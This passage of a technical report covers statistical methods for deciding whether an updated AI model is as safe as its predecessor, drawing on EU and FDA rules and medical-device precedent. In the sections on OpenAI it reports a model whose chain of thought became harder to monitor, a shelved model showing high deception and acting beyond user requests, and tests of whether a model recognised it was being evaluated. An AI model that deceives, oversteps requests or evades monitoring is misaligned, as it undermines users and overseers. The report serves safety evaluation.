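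The draft also asks companies to search systematically for relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and to describe how they avoided choosing studies for their favourable results.

#### Two meanings of a false positive

According to the FDA, the probability of a false positive is conditional on a positive conclusion in a Bayesian analysis and on a true null hypothesis in a frequentist one. In the example, with k = 20 and the prior from the eight updates, the developer releases any candidate with an observed regression below about 0.64 points. If that prior describes future candidates correctly, 81% of them pass, and 0.4% of those that pass are unacceptable. But a candidate whose true regression is exactly 1 point has a 15% chance of passing, six times the usual 2.5%. The 0.4% is low because such candidates are rare under the prior.

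The agency therefore also wants companies to check a design under pessimistic assumptions. If the true scale of the differences were 1.34 points (the upper end of the range from the eight updates), 0.8% of released models would be unacceptable, which is still low. If half of all candidates had a 1-point regression and the rest were as safe as their predecessors, about 13% of released models would be unacceptable.

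The draft assumes that the company and the agency have agreed beforehand to any trial that does not calibrate. A developer who alone decides whether to release its model has no agency to question its prior. That is a good reason to make the calibrated criterion the public rule and set its level from the expected losses. A developer who thinks a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a delay would then test at the 1% level, and the candidate, with a p-value of 0.042, would fail.

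### The European rule on "similarly safe" models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already attaches consequences to a comparison between two models. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies whose advanced models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Appendix 2 of that chapter explains when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

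The comparison needs a *safe reference model*. A model qualifies if it reached the market before the chapter was published, or if it went through the code's full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the EU's AI Office received a report on it. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Under the code, a developer is presumed to know its own models well enough. An incumbent would usually meet these conditions. The date rule is generous, because it lets an older model serve as the standard of safety without having passed the code's assessment.

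The new model is similarly safe with respect to a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the developer knows of no difference between the models, such as in capabilities or safeguards, that should be expected to raise the risk. Third, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on relevant benchmarks, where a higher score means more risk (as with the unsafe rate). Developers must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

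In statistics, a margin of error is usually the distance from an estimate to the end of its confidence interval. If the code means this, a candidate passes when its observed rise could be due to chance. The margin of error on the 2,000 prompts is 0.68 points, so the observed rise of 0.4 points would pass. On 500 prompts, with the same rates, the margin of error would be 1.36 points, and a candidate that scored 1.3 points worse would also pass. This would be the common mistake of accepting a non-significant result as proof of safety. The word "negligible" seems meant to prevent that mistake, since a margin of error of 1.36 points is not negligible when the base rate is 2%.

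The two phrases make better sense together if "negligible" sets the largest difference that developers may ignore and the "safety margin" is an allowance for uncertainty:

observed difference + z × SE < m

This is the non-inferiority test, where m is the negligible difference and z × SE is the safety margin. The test should be one-sided because the code accepts lower scores and refers to models that are "similarly safe or safer". A Bayesian could satisfy the same wording by showing a high posterior probability that δ is below m.

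The text does not specify two numbers that the result depends on, the largest difference that counts as negligible and the value of z. At the 2.5% level, the candidate passes if the largest negligible difference is 2 points and fails if it is 1 point. If it is half a point, even an equally safe candidate would need about 7,500 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. "Sufficiently wide" could mean a z of 1.645, 1.96 or 3. Unless the AI Office objected, a developer could choose both numbers after seeing the scores and still claim to have followed the text.

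#### Duties that fall away

A developer can gain from a generous choice, because a model that qualifies as similarly safe has fewer requirements to meet. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code, explains that developers must have independent outside experts evaluate a model unless it is similarly safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers must also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risks, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that similarly safe or safer models are exempt.

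The exemptions are reasonable if the comparison is sound, since repeating a full outside evaluation after every small update would be expensive and rarely find anything. But if a developer wrongly declares a model similarly safe, the outside evaluation that might have caught the mistake doesn't happen. The regression then lasts longer and does more harm, which raises k. A developer should therefore use a stricter level for this claim than for an ordinary release, and 2.5% looks like a minimum.

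### How OpenAI describes its comparisons

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes publicly how the company meets the European code, and also serves as its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. Before a release, it runs evaluations to see whether the model may have reached a new tier, and the decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

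The framework's rules for accepting a risk refer twice to "appropriate safety margins" but do not specify their size or include an equivalence or non-inferiority test.

OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This follows the logic of the reversed null hypothesis and puts the burden of proof in the right place. But OpenAI compares the model with a fixed tier, not with the previous version. A non-inferiority test against the incumbent would detect a new model that is clearly more dangerous than the last one but remains in the same tier. It would miss a model that is no worse than its predecessor but is still in a tier that requires more safeguards. A developer therefore needs both kinds of comparison.

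OpenAI compares versions when it announces them. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", where a jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. The company bases the claim on offline tests and on attempts by its own staff and outsiders to break the model. A statistician would take "significantly" to mean that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, while most readers would take it to mean "much", and either reading fits the sentence. If the improvement is as large as it sounds, the choice of test hardly matters, because the model will pass any non-inferiority test with a sensible margin.

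The same model did worse in another respect. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to the system card, the model's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and overseers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI released the model anyway. That can be defensible if other safeguards make up for the loss, but it means trading one kind of safety for another, and a non-inferiority test on either measure cannot determine whether that trade is acceptable.

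A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution about its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also said that readers should weigh that absence against the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring and its findings on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

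#### A model that OpenAI did not release

Later that month, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

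The case is evidence that a large developer is sometimes willing to keep the incumbent, even shortly before a planned launch. "Didn't quite meet the bar" is harder to interpret. The bar could have been a fixed limit on deception or a comparison with GPT-6 Astra. "Not quite" could mean that the model was measurably too deceptive, or that the tests left too much doubt. An outsider would want to know which, because a model that is too deceptive needs retraining, while inconclusive tests may only call for more testing.

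The case also gives a rough idea of how long such a delay lasts. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. If a developer that rejects a model has a better one ready in a month or two, a needless delay is a moderate loss, and values of k well above 20 seem reasonable for deception in a model that acts on its own.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also separates two release decisions, one for internal use of a model and one for its release to the public. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it. Each stage should have its own k, because a model inside the company has fewer users and staff can shut it off faster, but it may also have access to valuable systems.

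### Release, keep the incumbent or gather more data

A developer whose data are inconclusive can test more prompts before deciding, and the expected-loss calculation can include this option. Suppose the developer could test another 2,000 prompts and then either release the update or keep the predecessor, whichever has the lower expected loss. Before running the second test, the developer can use the current posterior to predict how likely each possible result is, and average the loss from the resulting decisions over those results.

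The table gives the expected loss of each option, calculated with the prior from the eight updates and measured in units of one needless delay. It covers the candidate's observed regression of 0.4 points and the earlier variation in which the discordant prompts split 33 to 15, a regression of 0.9 points. The last column includes 0.1 for the time and expense of the second test.

| Observed regression | k | Release now | Keep the incumbent | Test 2,000 more, then decide |
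|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 20 | **0.23** | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 points | 100 | 1.14 | 0.99 | **0.43** |
| 0.9 points | 20 | 3.1 | 0.84 | **0.72** |
| 0.9 points | 100 | 16 | **0.84** | 0.87 |

With k = 20, the candidate is already safe enough, and a second test would cost slightly more than it could save. With k = 100, releasing the candidate and keeping the incumbent are nearly equally good choices, so more data are most valuable here. The second test would then have a 79% chance of ending in a release. In the last row, the regression of 0.9 points is so close to the margin that 2,000 more prompts would probably not change the decision to keep the incumbent.

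#### Planning the second look

Testing a candidate twice gives it a second chance to pass, which raises the false-clearance rate, although posterior probabilities need no correction for the repeated test. If the developer applies the 2.5% non-inferiority test after 2,000 prompts and again after 4,000, a candidate with a 1-point regression passes about 4.2% of the time. Under the FDA draft, companies that plan such interim decisions should specify a success criterion for each one. If they calibrate those criteria, they should also control the error rate across all the decisions.

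A standard correction for two equally spaced tests is to require a z_upper of 2.18 both times instead of 1.96. With a 1-point margin and 2.4% of prompts discordant, a developer could announce this rule in advance:

| Observed regression after 2,000 prompts | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 points | Release |
| 0.24 to 0.9 points | Run 2,000 new prompts, then release if the regression over all 4,000 is below 0.46 points; otherwise keep the incumbent |
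| 0.9 points or more | Keep the incumbent |

The false-clearance rate of the whole procedure is at most about 2.5%. The developer may choose the 0.9-point limit freely, because giving up early can only reduce the number of false clearances. The limit does affect how often an acceptable candidate fails.

The candidate's measured regression of 0.4 points would send it to the second test. Its chance of release would then be 94% if it is really as safe as the incumbent, 65% if its true regression is 0.4 points, and 9% if its true regression is 1 point. If the new prompts split 28 to 20 as the old ones did, the regression over all 4,000 prompts would again be 0.4 points, and the developer could release the model.

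The second batch must contain new requests from the same source as the first 2,000. The candidate must also stay the same. If the developer retrains it between the two tests, the retrained model is a new candidate and testing must start over.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model whose remaining risk is too high can still be released if further safeguards reduce that risk enough. For the 2,000 requests, the safeguard might be a filter that blocks dangerous answers before users see them. The developer should then run the comparison again with the filter in place, using new prompts if engineers tuned the filter on the old ones.

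## Testing several benchmarks, several candidates and successive updates

So far, this report has compared one candidate with one incumbent on a single set of 2,000 requests. Real releases are rarely that simple. An update can make a model safer on average but more dangerous on one subject, so developers divide their prompts into *slices*, such as topics or languages, and check each one. They may also train several candidates and pick one, look at the results before the test ends, and release another update a few months later. Each of these practices changes how often an unacceptable model passes the test.

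### Requiring every slice to pass

Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that harms one slice. They gave each slice 512 paired observations and tolerated a drop of up to 2 points in its score. The harmed slice truly fell by 2.2 points, while every other slice rose by 8. With 8 or 32 slices, the average score had therefore improved, but the candidate was still unacceptable. Over 20,000 trials, the release rules let it through this often:

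| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measured drop exceeds 2 points | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No test detects harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes an exact non-inferiority test at 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| The same, with the 5% divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The rule that tests for harm gets worse as slices are added because it corrects for the number of tests. Someone who runs 32 tests for harm at the 5% level will probably get at least one false alarm, so Zhang and colleagues ran each test at 5% / 32, or about 0.16%. This protects good candidates from false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect.

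The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. Its null hypothesis is that at least one slice has regressed by the margin or more, and the developer rejects it only if every slice passes. Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. Suppose the candidate is unacceptable on questions about weapons. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the weapons test, and requiring it to pass other tests before release cannot raise that chance. The argument also holds when results on different slices are correlated. TOST runs both of its tests at the full 5% for the same reason.

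The developer still needs to divide the 5% by the number of slices to make a separate claim about each slice, such as when reporting a set of confidence intervals that are all correct at once. For a single release decision, the division only makes the test stricter than intended.

#### The cost to safe candidates

A safe candidate also has to pass every test, and each one gives it another chance to fail by bad luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that had improved by 1 point on every slice. It passed this often at the 5% level:

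| Observations per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that chance errors on different slices are unrelated. When the simulated slices shared all their random variation, the candidate passed all 32 tests about 96% of the time with 512 observations each, because the same chance errors affected every slice.

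Suppose the developer has eight categories of harmful request with 2,000 prompts each, a 1-point margin and 2.4% discordant prompts. At the 2.5% level, an equally safe candidate has an 82% chance of passing in one category but only a 21% chance of passing in all eight. Raising the chance of passing all eight to 80% takes about 3,600 prompts per category, compared with 1,900 if there were only one category. Splitting the original 2,000 prompts across the eight categories would leave each with only about six discordant prompts, far too few for the test.

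A candidate that passes on every slice can also be worse on average, because it could be slightly worse on each one. A developer who wants a tighter limit on the overall regression can add it as a ninth requirement, again without any correction.

#### An experiment that always kept the incumbent

Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice. They trained an incumbent, then continued its training on only the digits 0 to 4, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. To repair the damage, they blended the weights of the old and new networks, using either one proportion throughout or a separate proportion for each layer. The selected blends scored 94.9% and 94.8%, about the same as the incumbent. But the chosen blend failed the release test in all five repetitions, so the procedure kept the incumbent.

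No proposed blend passed when they continued the training on all ten digits, either. The updated network's accuracy rose to 95.9%, and the blends scored 95.7% and 95.4%.

The release test had about 36 images of each digit and tolerated a drop of 3 points. It used Hoeffding's inequality, which at that sample size requires a measured improvement of about 38 points, and this is impossible when the incumbent is already more than 90% accurate. A candidate that matched the incumbent on all 36 images would have failed even a sharper test, because a network with a true loss of 3 points could produce that result a third of the time. Ruling out such a loss would take at least 99 images with no new errors.

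The digits experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether blending works, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to large language models. In a separate simulation, blending two parts of a model in different proportions kept 42% of an update's gain, compared with 11% for a single proportion. But the researchers had constructed that update so that separate proportions would help. The digits experiment is more useful as a reason to check, before testing, whether any realistic candidate could pass on every slice.

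### Choosing among several candidates

When a candidate is tested on several slices, a bad one must pass every test to be released. But if a developer tests many candidates and releases any that passes, only one bad candidate has to pass by chance.

Zhang and colleagues simulated candidates whose true scores had all dropped by 2.05 points, just beyond a tolerance of 2. Each had a roughly 3.6% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. When they tested 100 such candidates and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

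The simulated candidates had independent errors. Checkpoints from one training run, tested on the same prompts, usually succeed and fail together, so the increase would be smaller in practice. The increase can still matter with only a few candidates. If five independent candidates each have a 1-point regression, at least one passes a 2.5% test about 12% of the time.

Dividing the significance level by the number of candidates works whether or not the candidates are related. With five candidates, each test would use a 0.5% level, and an equally safe candidate would need about 2,800 prompts instead of 1,900 for an 80% chance of passing. If the candidates must also pass on several slices, the developer still divides only by the number of candidates.

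Another method is to fix the order of testing in advance. The developer tests each candidate at the full 2.5% level, stops at the first failure, and may release any candidate that passed. To release an unacceptable model, the developer must wrongly pass the first unacceptable one in the order, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. But an early failure ends the search, even if the next candidate is excellent.

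Usually the simplest solution is to use separate prompts for choosing and for testing. The developer can compare hundreds of candidates on a development set, pick one, and test only that one on prompts not used to choose it. If the developer repairs a candidate that failed and tests it again on the same prompts, the problem returns, because the developer is again searching for a version that happens to pass.

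### The probability that every slice is acceptable

A Bayesian can calculate the *joint* posterior probability that the candidate's regression is below the margin on every slice. If the slices are independent in both the prior and the data, this is the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose all eight categories gave the running example's result, a 0.4-point rise on 2,000 prompts, and the developer used the prior from the eight earlier updates. The probability of non-inferiority is 98.9% in each category, but the joint probability is

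0.989⁸ ≈ 91%

A developer who thinks a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a needless delay requires at least a 95.2% probability that the candidate is safe enough. The candidate would meet that standard in every category but fail it overall. The intersection–union test has no corresponding penalty, because it limits the chance of clearing any given bad candidate, whereas the joint probability adds up all the ways this candidate might be bad.

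Separate Bayes factors cannot simply be multiplied to get the overall one. In each category the one-sided factor is 5.3, and multiplying eight of them gives about 620,000. That number compares "acceptable in all eight categories" with "unacceptable in all eight". The developer needs to compare "acceptable in all eight" with "unacceptable in at least one", which covers 255 different combinations of good and bad categories. The right calculation uses the joint probabilities:

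prior probability that all eight are acceptable = 62%, odds of 1.65 to 1

posterior probability that all eight are acceptable = 91%, odds of 10.4 to 1

Bayes factor = 10.4 / 1.65 ≈ 6.3

The product can also hide a bad category. Bayes factors of 50 in seven categories and 1/10 in an eighth multiply to 78 billion, but with even prior odds in every category, the probability that all eight are acceptable is only 8%.

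The independent prior becomes less reasonable as the number of slices grows. With 32 slices, it implies only a 15% chance, before any testing, that the candidate is acceptable on all of them. A change that weakens refusals in one category often weakens them in others, so a hierarchical prior that allows regressions to be correlated across slices is more realistic.

With such a prior, the developer can estimate the joint probability by drawing samples from the posterior. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same technique within a single benchmark. They estimate how often a model shows a given behaviour on each prompt, then simulate the distribution of summaries such as the refusal rate on the worst prompt, which an average over prompts can hide.

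### Stopping when the results look clear

Running an AI agent through long tasks is expensive, so a developer may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test inflates the error rate, as the two-stage test in the previous section illustrated.

Some Bayesians argue that their methods do not have this problem. According to *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015), the Bayes factor doesn't depend on the stopping rule, so experimenters may stop whenever they like and cannot mislead anyone even if they keep the rule secret. If the decision to stop depends only on the data so far, it multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor under both hypotheses, and that factor cancels in the ratio.

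*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three senses of the claim that Bayes factors can handle early stopping. The first is that the Bayes factor has the same value under any stopping rule, as in the argument above. The second is that the resulting odds are accurate on average, which requires a prior that describes the candidates correctly. The third is that the false positive rate stays below a stated limit. Whether the claim holds in practice depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis.

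For a release test, the limit on false positives is the difficult part. Suppose the developer uses a very wide prior and releases the candidate as soon as the one-sided Bayes factor reaches 39, which corresponds to a p-value of 2.5%. A candidate with a true regression of exactly 1 point then passes this often:

| Equally spaced looks at the data | False clearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
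| 5 | about 7% |
| 10 | about 10% |

If the developer kept testing indefinitely, this candidate would be certain to pass eventually, although it could take an enormous number of prompts. Its measured regression keeps fluctuating around 1 point, and sooner or later a fluctuation is large enough, relative to the standard error, to look like convincing evidence.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) explains that the false-positive rate is controlled when the null hypothesis is a single exact value. The chance that the Bayes factor against a true null of this kind ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. But a release test must reject a hypothesis that covers every regression of 1 point or more, so the limit applies only to the average false-positive rate over those regressions, weighted by the prior. The rate for a regression exactly at the margin is higher than that average.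 Testing for a difference of exactly zero does not solve this, because it limits false alarms, not false clearances.

This matters less to a developer who trusts the prior, but one who has promised outsiders a maximum false-clearance rate needs a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

#### Methods that allow repeated looks

If the developer can fix the number of looks in advance, a *group sequential* test raises the threshold at each look. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a z_upper of 2.41 instead of 1.96 at each one keeps the overall error rate at 2.5%.

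A different method allows a look after every prompt. The developer starts with a score of 1, puts the prompts in random order, and after each prompt multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (0.01 − x)

Here x is +1 if only the candidate's answer was unsafe, −1 if only the incumbent's was, and 0 otherwise. The 0.01 is the 1-point margin, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes beforehand. If the true regression is 1 point or more, x is at least 0.01 on average, so the multiplier is at most 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. Releasing the candidate only when the score reaches 40 therefore keeps the chance of false clearance at or below 2.5%, however often the developer checks the score.

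If 2.4% of prompts are discordant, a λ of 0.37 works well. Each prompt on which the versions behave alike then multiplies the score by 1.0037, each failure by the incumbent alone by 1.37, and each failure by the candidate alone by 0.63. After the original 2,000 prompts, the score would be only 2.2. An equally safe candidate would need about 2,000 prompts on average to reach 40, but some would need more than 4,000. The guarantee requires independent prompts, but not the normal approximation or a correct guess of the discordant share.

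Kher and colleagues use early results to choose which prompt to run next. Their method repeats prompts whose outcome is still uncertain more often than those that always give the same result. On two benchmarks of AI agents, it reached its estimates with 43% to 44% fewer runs than running every prompt equally often. On JailbreakBench, however, it had little advantage, because GPT-4o mini behaved the same way on nearly all of the 100 harmful prompts. The method is likely to have little advantage for a model with a 2% unsafe rate, too. It also measures uncertainty about a fixed set of prompts, so a developer would still have to calibrate the release rule separately.

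### Small regressions that add up

Suppose the developer releases five updates and tests each one against its immediate predecessor with a 1-point margin. Each update could be almost 1 point worse than the last and still fall within the margin. After five updates, the unsafe rate could have risen from 2% to nearly 7% even if none of the clearances were false.

Larger benchmarks do not prevent this. An update with a true regression of 0.6 points has about a 21% chance of passing at the 2.5% level on 2,000 prompts, but a 95% chance on 20,000. Five such updates in a row would add up to a regression of 3 points. More data help the developer confirm that a regression is smaller than the margin, and the test treats any such regression as acceptable.

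The losses accumulate only if updates tend to reduce safety. If updates were equally likely to improve or reduce it, many of the changes would cancel out. But developers usually choose updates for other qualities, such as capability or cost, so a small average loss of safety is plausible.

Medical researchers call the problem *bio-creep*. A slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard, and then serves as the comparison for the next one. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. For each margin, they simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the one it was compared with. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse by some amount. If only half were worse, an average of 36% of the treatments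 that passed would be worse. Because the calculation counts even a tiny shortfall, it is evidence that the usual margins leave room for decline, but not that treatments have declined.

Anything that makes two treatments look more alike speeds up the process. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Prompts that rarely reveal differences between models, or a grader that misses failures, could have the same effect on a series of model updates.

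*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drug trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. A new drug then has to keep enough of the benefit those trials showed, however many drugs have come in between.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Software is much easier to update than a drug, so a long chain of comparisons can form quickly. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated companies that keep proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. An acceptable version had to improve sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) without making the other more than 5 points worse.

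In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Every step was acceptable, but the program slowly got worse on both. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between long declines and recoveries. The policies led to these final sensitivities:

| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
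|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the previous version allowed a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Testing against the original version prevented that, but in the second simulation it let the program lose much of what it had gained, because almost any later version was still better than the original.

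Testing against every approved version did well in both. The new version has to pass all the comparisons, so Feng and colleagues did not need to correct for the number of predecessors. They did limit the errors that build up over many proposals, to an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. A variant of this policy gives the company a larger allowance each time a version proves superior to the previous benchmark. When proposals improved quickly, both policies adopted good versions somewhat later than the simpler ones.

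These results come from 50 simulated runs per setting, and most assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, testing against every approved version no longer worked, and the final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the first version. AI developers face a similar risk when users or attackers change their methods, because a version that looks better on current prompts may be worse on later ones.

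#### Change control plans

Since December 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to get a *predetermined change control plan* approved together with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, and assessing the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. The manufacturer should not make a change that fails its test unless it can resolve the failure. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025.

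When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a device is equivalent to an existing one, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code fixes the reference as the version that the agency cleared before any changes under the plan. The guidance adds that a modified version can become a reference only after the agency has reviewed and cleared it in a later application. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also restricts which models can serve as a reference.

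A recent update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans, followed such a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran the new version and the originally authorised one on the same 300 patients. The new version's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1) and its specificity 1.4 points higher (95% interval −0.5 to +3.7). The new version easily passed a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin.

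AI developers could usefully copy the paired design and the fixed reference, but the 10-point margin is too wide. The original version detected only 41% of the cases, so a 10-point drop would have meant missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. If the company tests later versions on the same 300 patients, it will also increasingly select versions that suit those patients.

Such plans matter because ordinary safety reporting can miss a slow decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that more than 1,500 devices using machine learning had FDA authorisation or clearance by June 2026. The agency's adverse event database cannot capture their gradual degradation, because it is not a reportable event. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add change control plans to European device law too, though only for changes manufacturers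 can anticipate when they apply.

### The last version or a fixed reference

Software teams often compare each version only with the one before. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that tests whether small changes to a text, such as extra spaces or typing errors, alter a classifier's answers. When a team accepts a new version, that version's results become the baseline for the next comparison. Across three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions, including one where accuracy had risen from 46% to 73% but the classifier had become much more sensitive to extra spaces. Comparing only successive versions can catch sudden changes, but it would miss a series of losses that each stay below the threshold.

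Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways to limit accumulated losses but tested neither. The developer can divide a total tolerance among the whole series of updates, or compare every update with a fixed reference. Dividing the tolerance requires many prompts. If five updates share a total of 1 point equally, each has a margin of 0.2 points, and an equally safe candidate needs about 47,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing at the 2.5% level.

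With a fixed reference, every test can use the full 1-point margin. Later versions will probably disagree with the reference on more prompts than they do with their immediate predecessor, but even if the discordant share rose from 2.4% to 4%, about 3,100 prompts would be enough. The developer has to keep the old model and should test on new prompts, or at least on prompts that nobody used to develop the later versions.

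Comparing every update with the original model becomes too lenient once safety improves. Suppose an early update lowers the unsafe rate from 2% to 1%. A later candidate at almost 3% would still be within 1 point of the original model, although it would give nearly three times as many unsafe answers as the version it replaces. Also testing against the previous version would block that jump, but several smaller increases could still raise the rate to almost 3%.

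The developer can prevent this by moving the reference whenever a new version proves safer than the current one, but not when it is merely non-inferior. Each candidate would then have to be non-inferior to both the reference and the last version. Because it must pass both tests, neither needs a stricter significance level. Over many releases, however, the chances of a false clearance still add up. Running each of five release tests at 0.5% would keep the total at 2.5%, but an endless series of updates would need ever stricter tests to stay within any fixed total. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic tests in between.

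## Checking what a passed benchmark test leaves unproved

A candidate can pass every test against both the last version and a fixed reference and still be more dangerous in ways the tests didn't measure. The non-inferiority test, TOST and the Bayes factor for equivalence all concern an average over requests like the 2,000 in the benchmark, under one set of instructions, tools and temperature.

### Changed answers behind similar averages

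The two unsafe rates in the running example differ by 0.4 points, a net change of 8 prompts, but 48 prompts changed verdict. The candidate gave unsafe answers to 28 requests that the incumbent had handled safely, and safe answers to 20 that the incumbent had handled unsafely. Those 20 improvements reduce the net difference, but they don't reduce the harm that any of the 28 new unsafe answers could cause.

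Updates can reshuffle answers far more than this. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied how often a correct answer turns wrong when a newer version replaces an older one. They used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, so the results concern correctness and not safety. Each version answered each question once, at temperature 0. The share of correct answers that turned wrong ranged from 2.6% to 55.2% over the five main updates:

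| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Correct before the update | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

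The Llama update would pass an equivalence test (TOST) at the 5% level with a 2-point margin, although nearly three in ten of the correct answers had turned wrong. On 3,000 questions, a drop of 0.6 points is about 18 answers, so if about 277 answers changed from right to wrong, about 259 must have changed from wrong to right. Those changes give a standard error of 0.77 points, which is small enough for the update to pass.

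Some of this reshuffling is probably guesswork. The older Llama model got only 32% of the questions right, and the answers that turned wrong were mostly ones it had given with low confidence. Because each version answered each question only once, the count also cannot distinguish a lasting change from a near tie between answers that any small alteration would reverse. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests should be steadier. In the running example, 28 of the incumbent's 1,960 safe answers, or 1.4%, turned unsafe.

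#### Inspecting the discordant prompts

The developer should first rerun both versions on the 48 discordant prompts, perhaps 20 times each, and exclude the original answers, which are a biased sample because the prompts were chosen for their disagreement. If each version answers a prompt unsafely 20% of the time, a single comparison will be discordant 32% of the time even though nothing has changed.

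People can then read the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and sort them by topic and severity. Suppose 12 of the 28 new failures are about poisons, but only 100 of the 2,000 prompts are. By chance alone, we would expect only one or two of the failures to be about poisons. The developer should write new prompts about poisons and test them separately, because the old prompts can't confirm a pattern that was found in them.

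The answers to the 20 prompts on which both versions failed also need reading. The incumbent may have given a vague answer and the candidate a usable recipe, and a yes/no mark counts both as failures. Gautam and colleagues grade answers on five levels of severity and report the share of the worst failures separately, because a good average can hide them. When they compared Borealis and Gemma 3 for use in Norwegian public services, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

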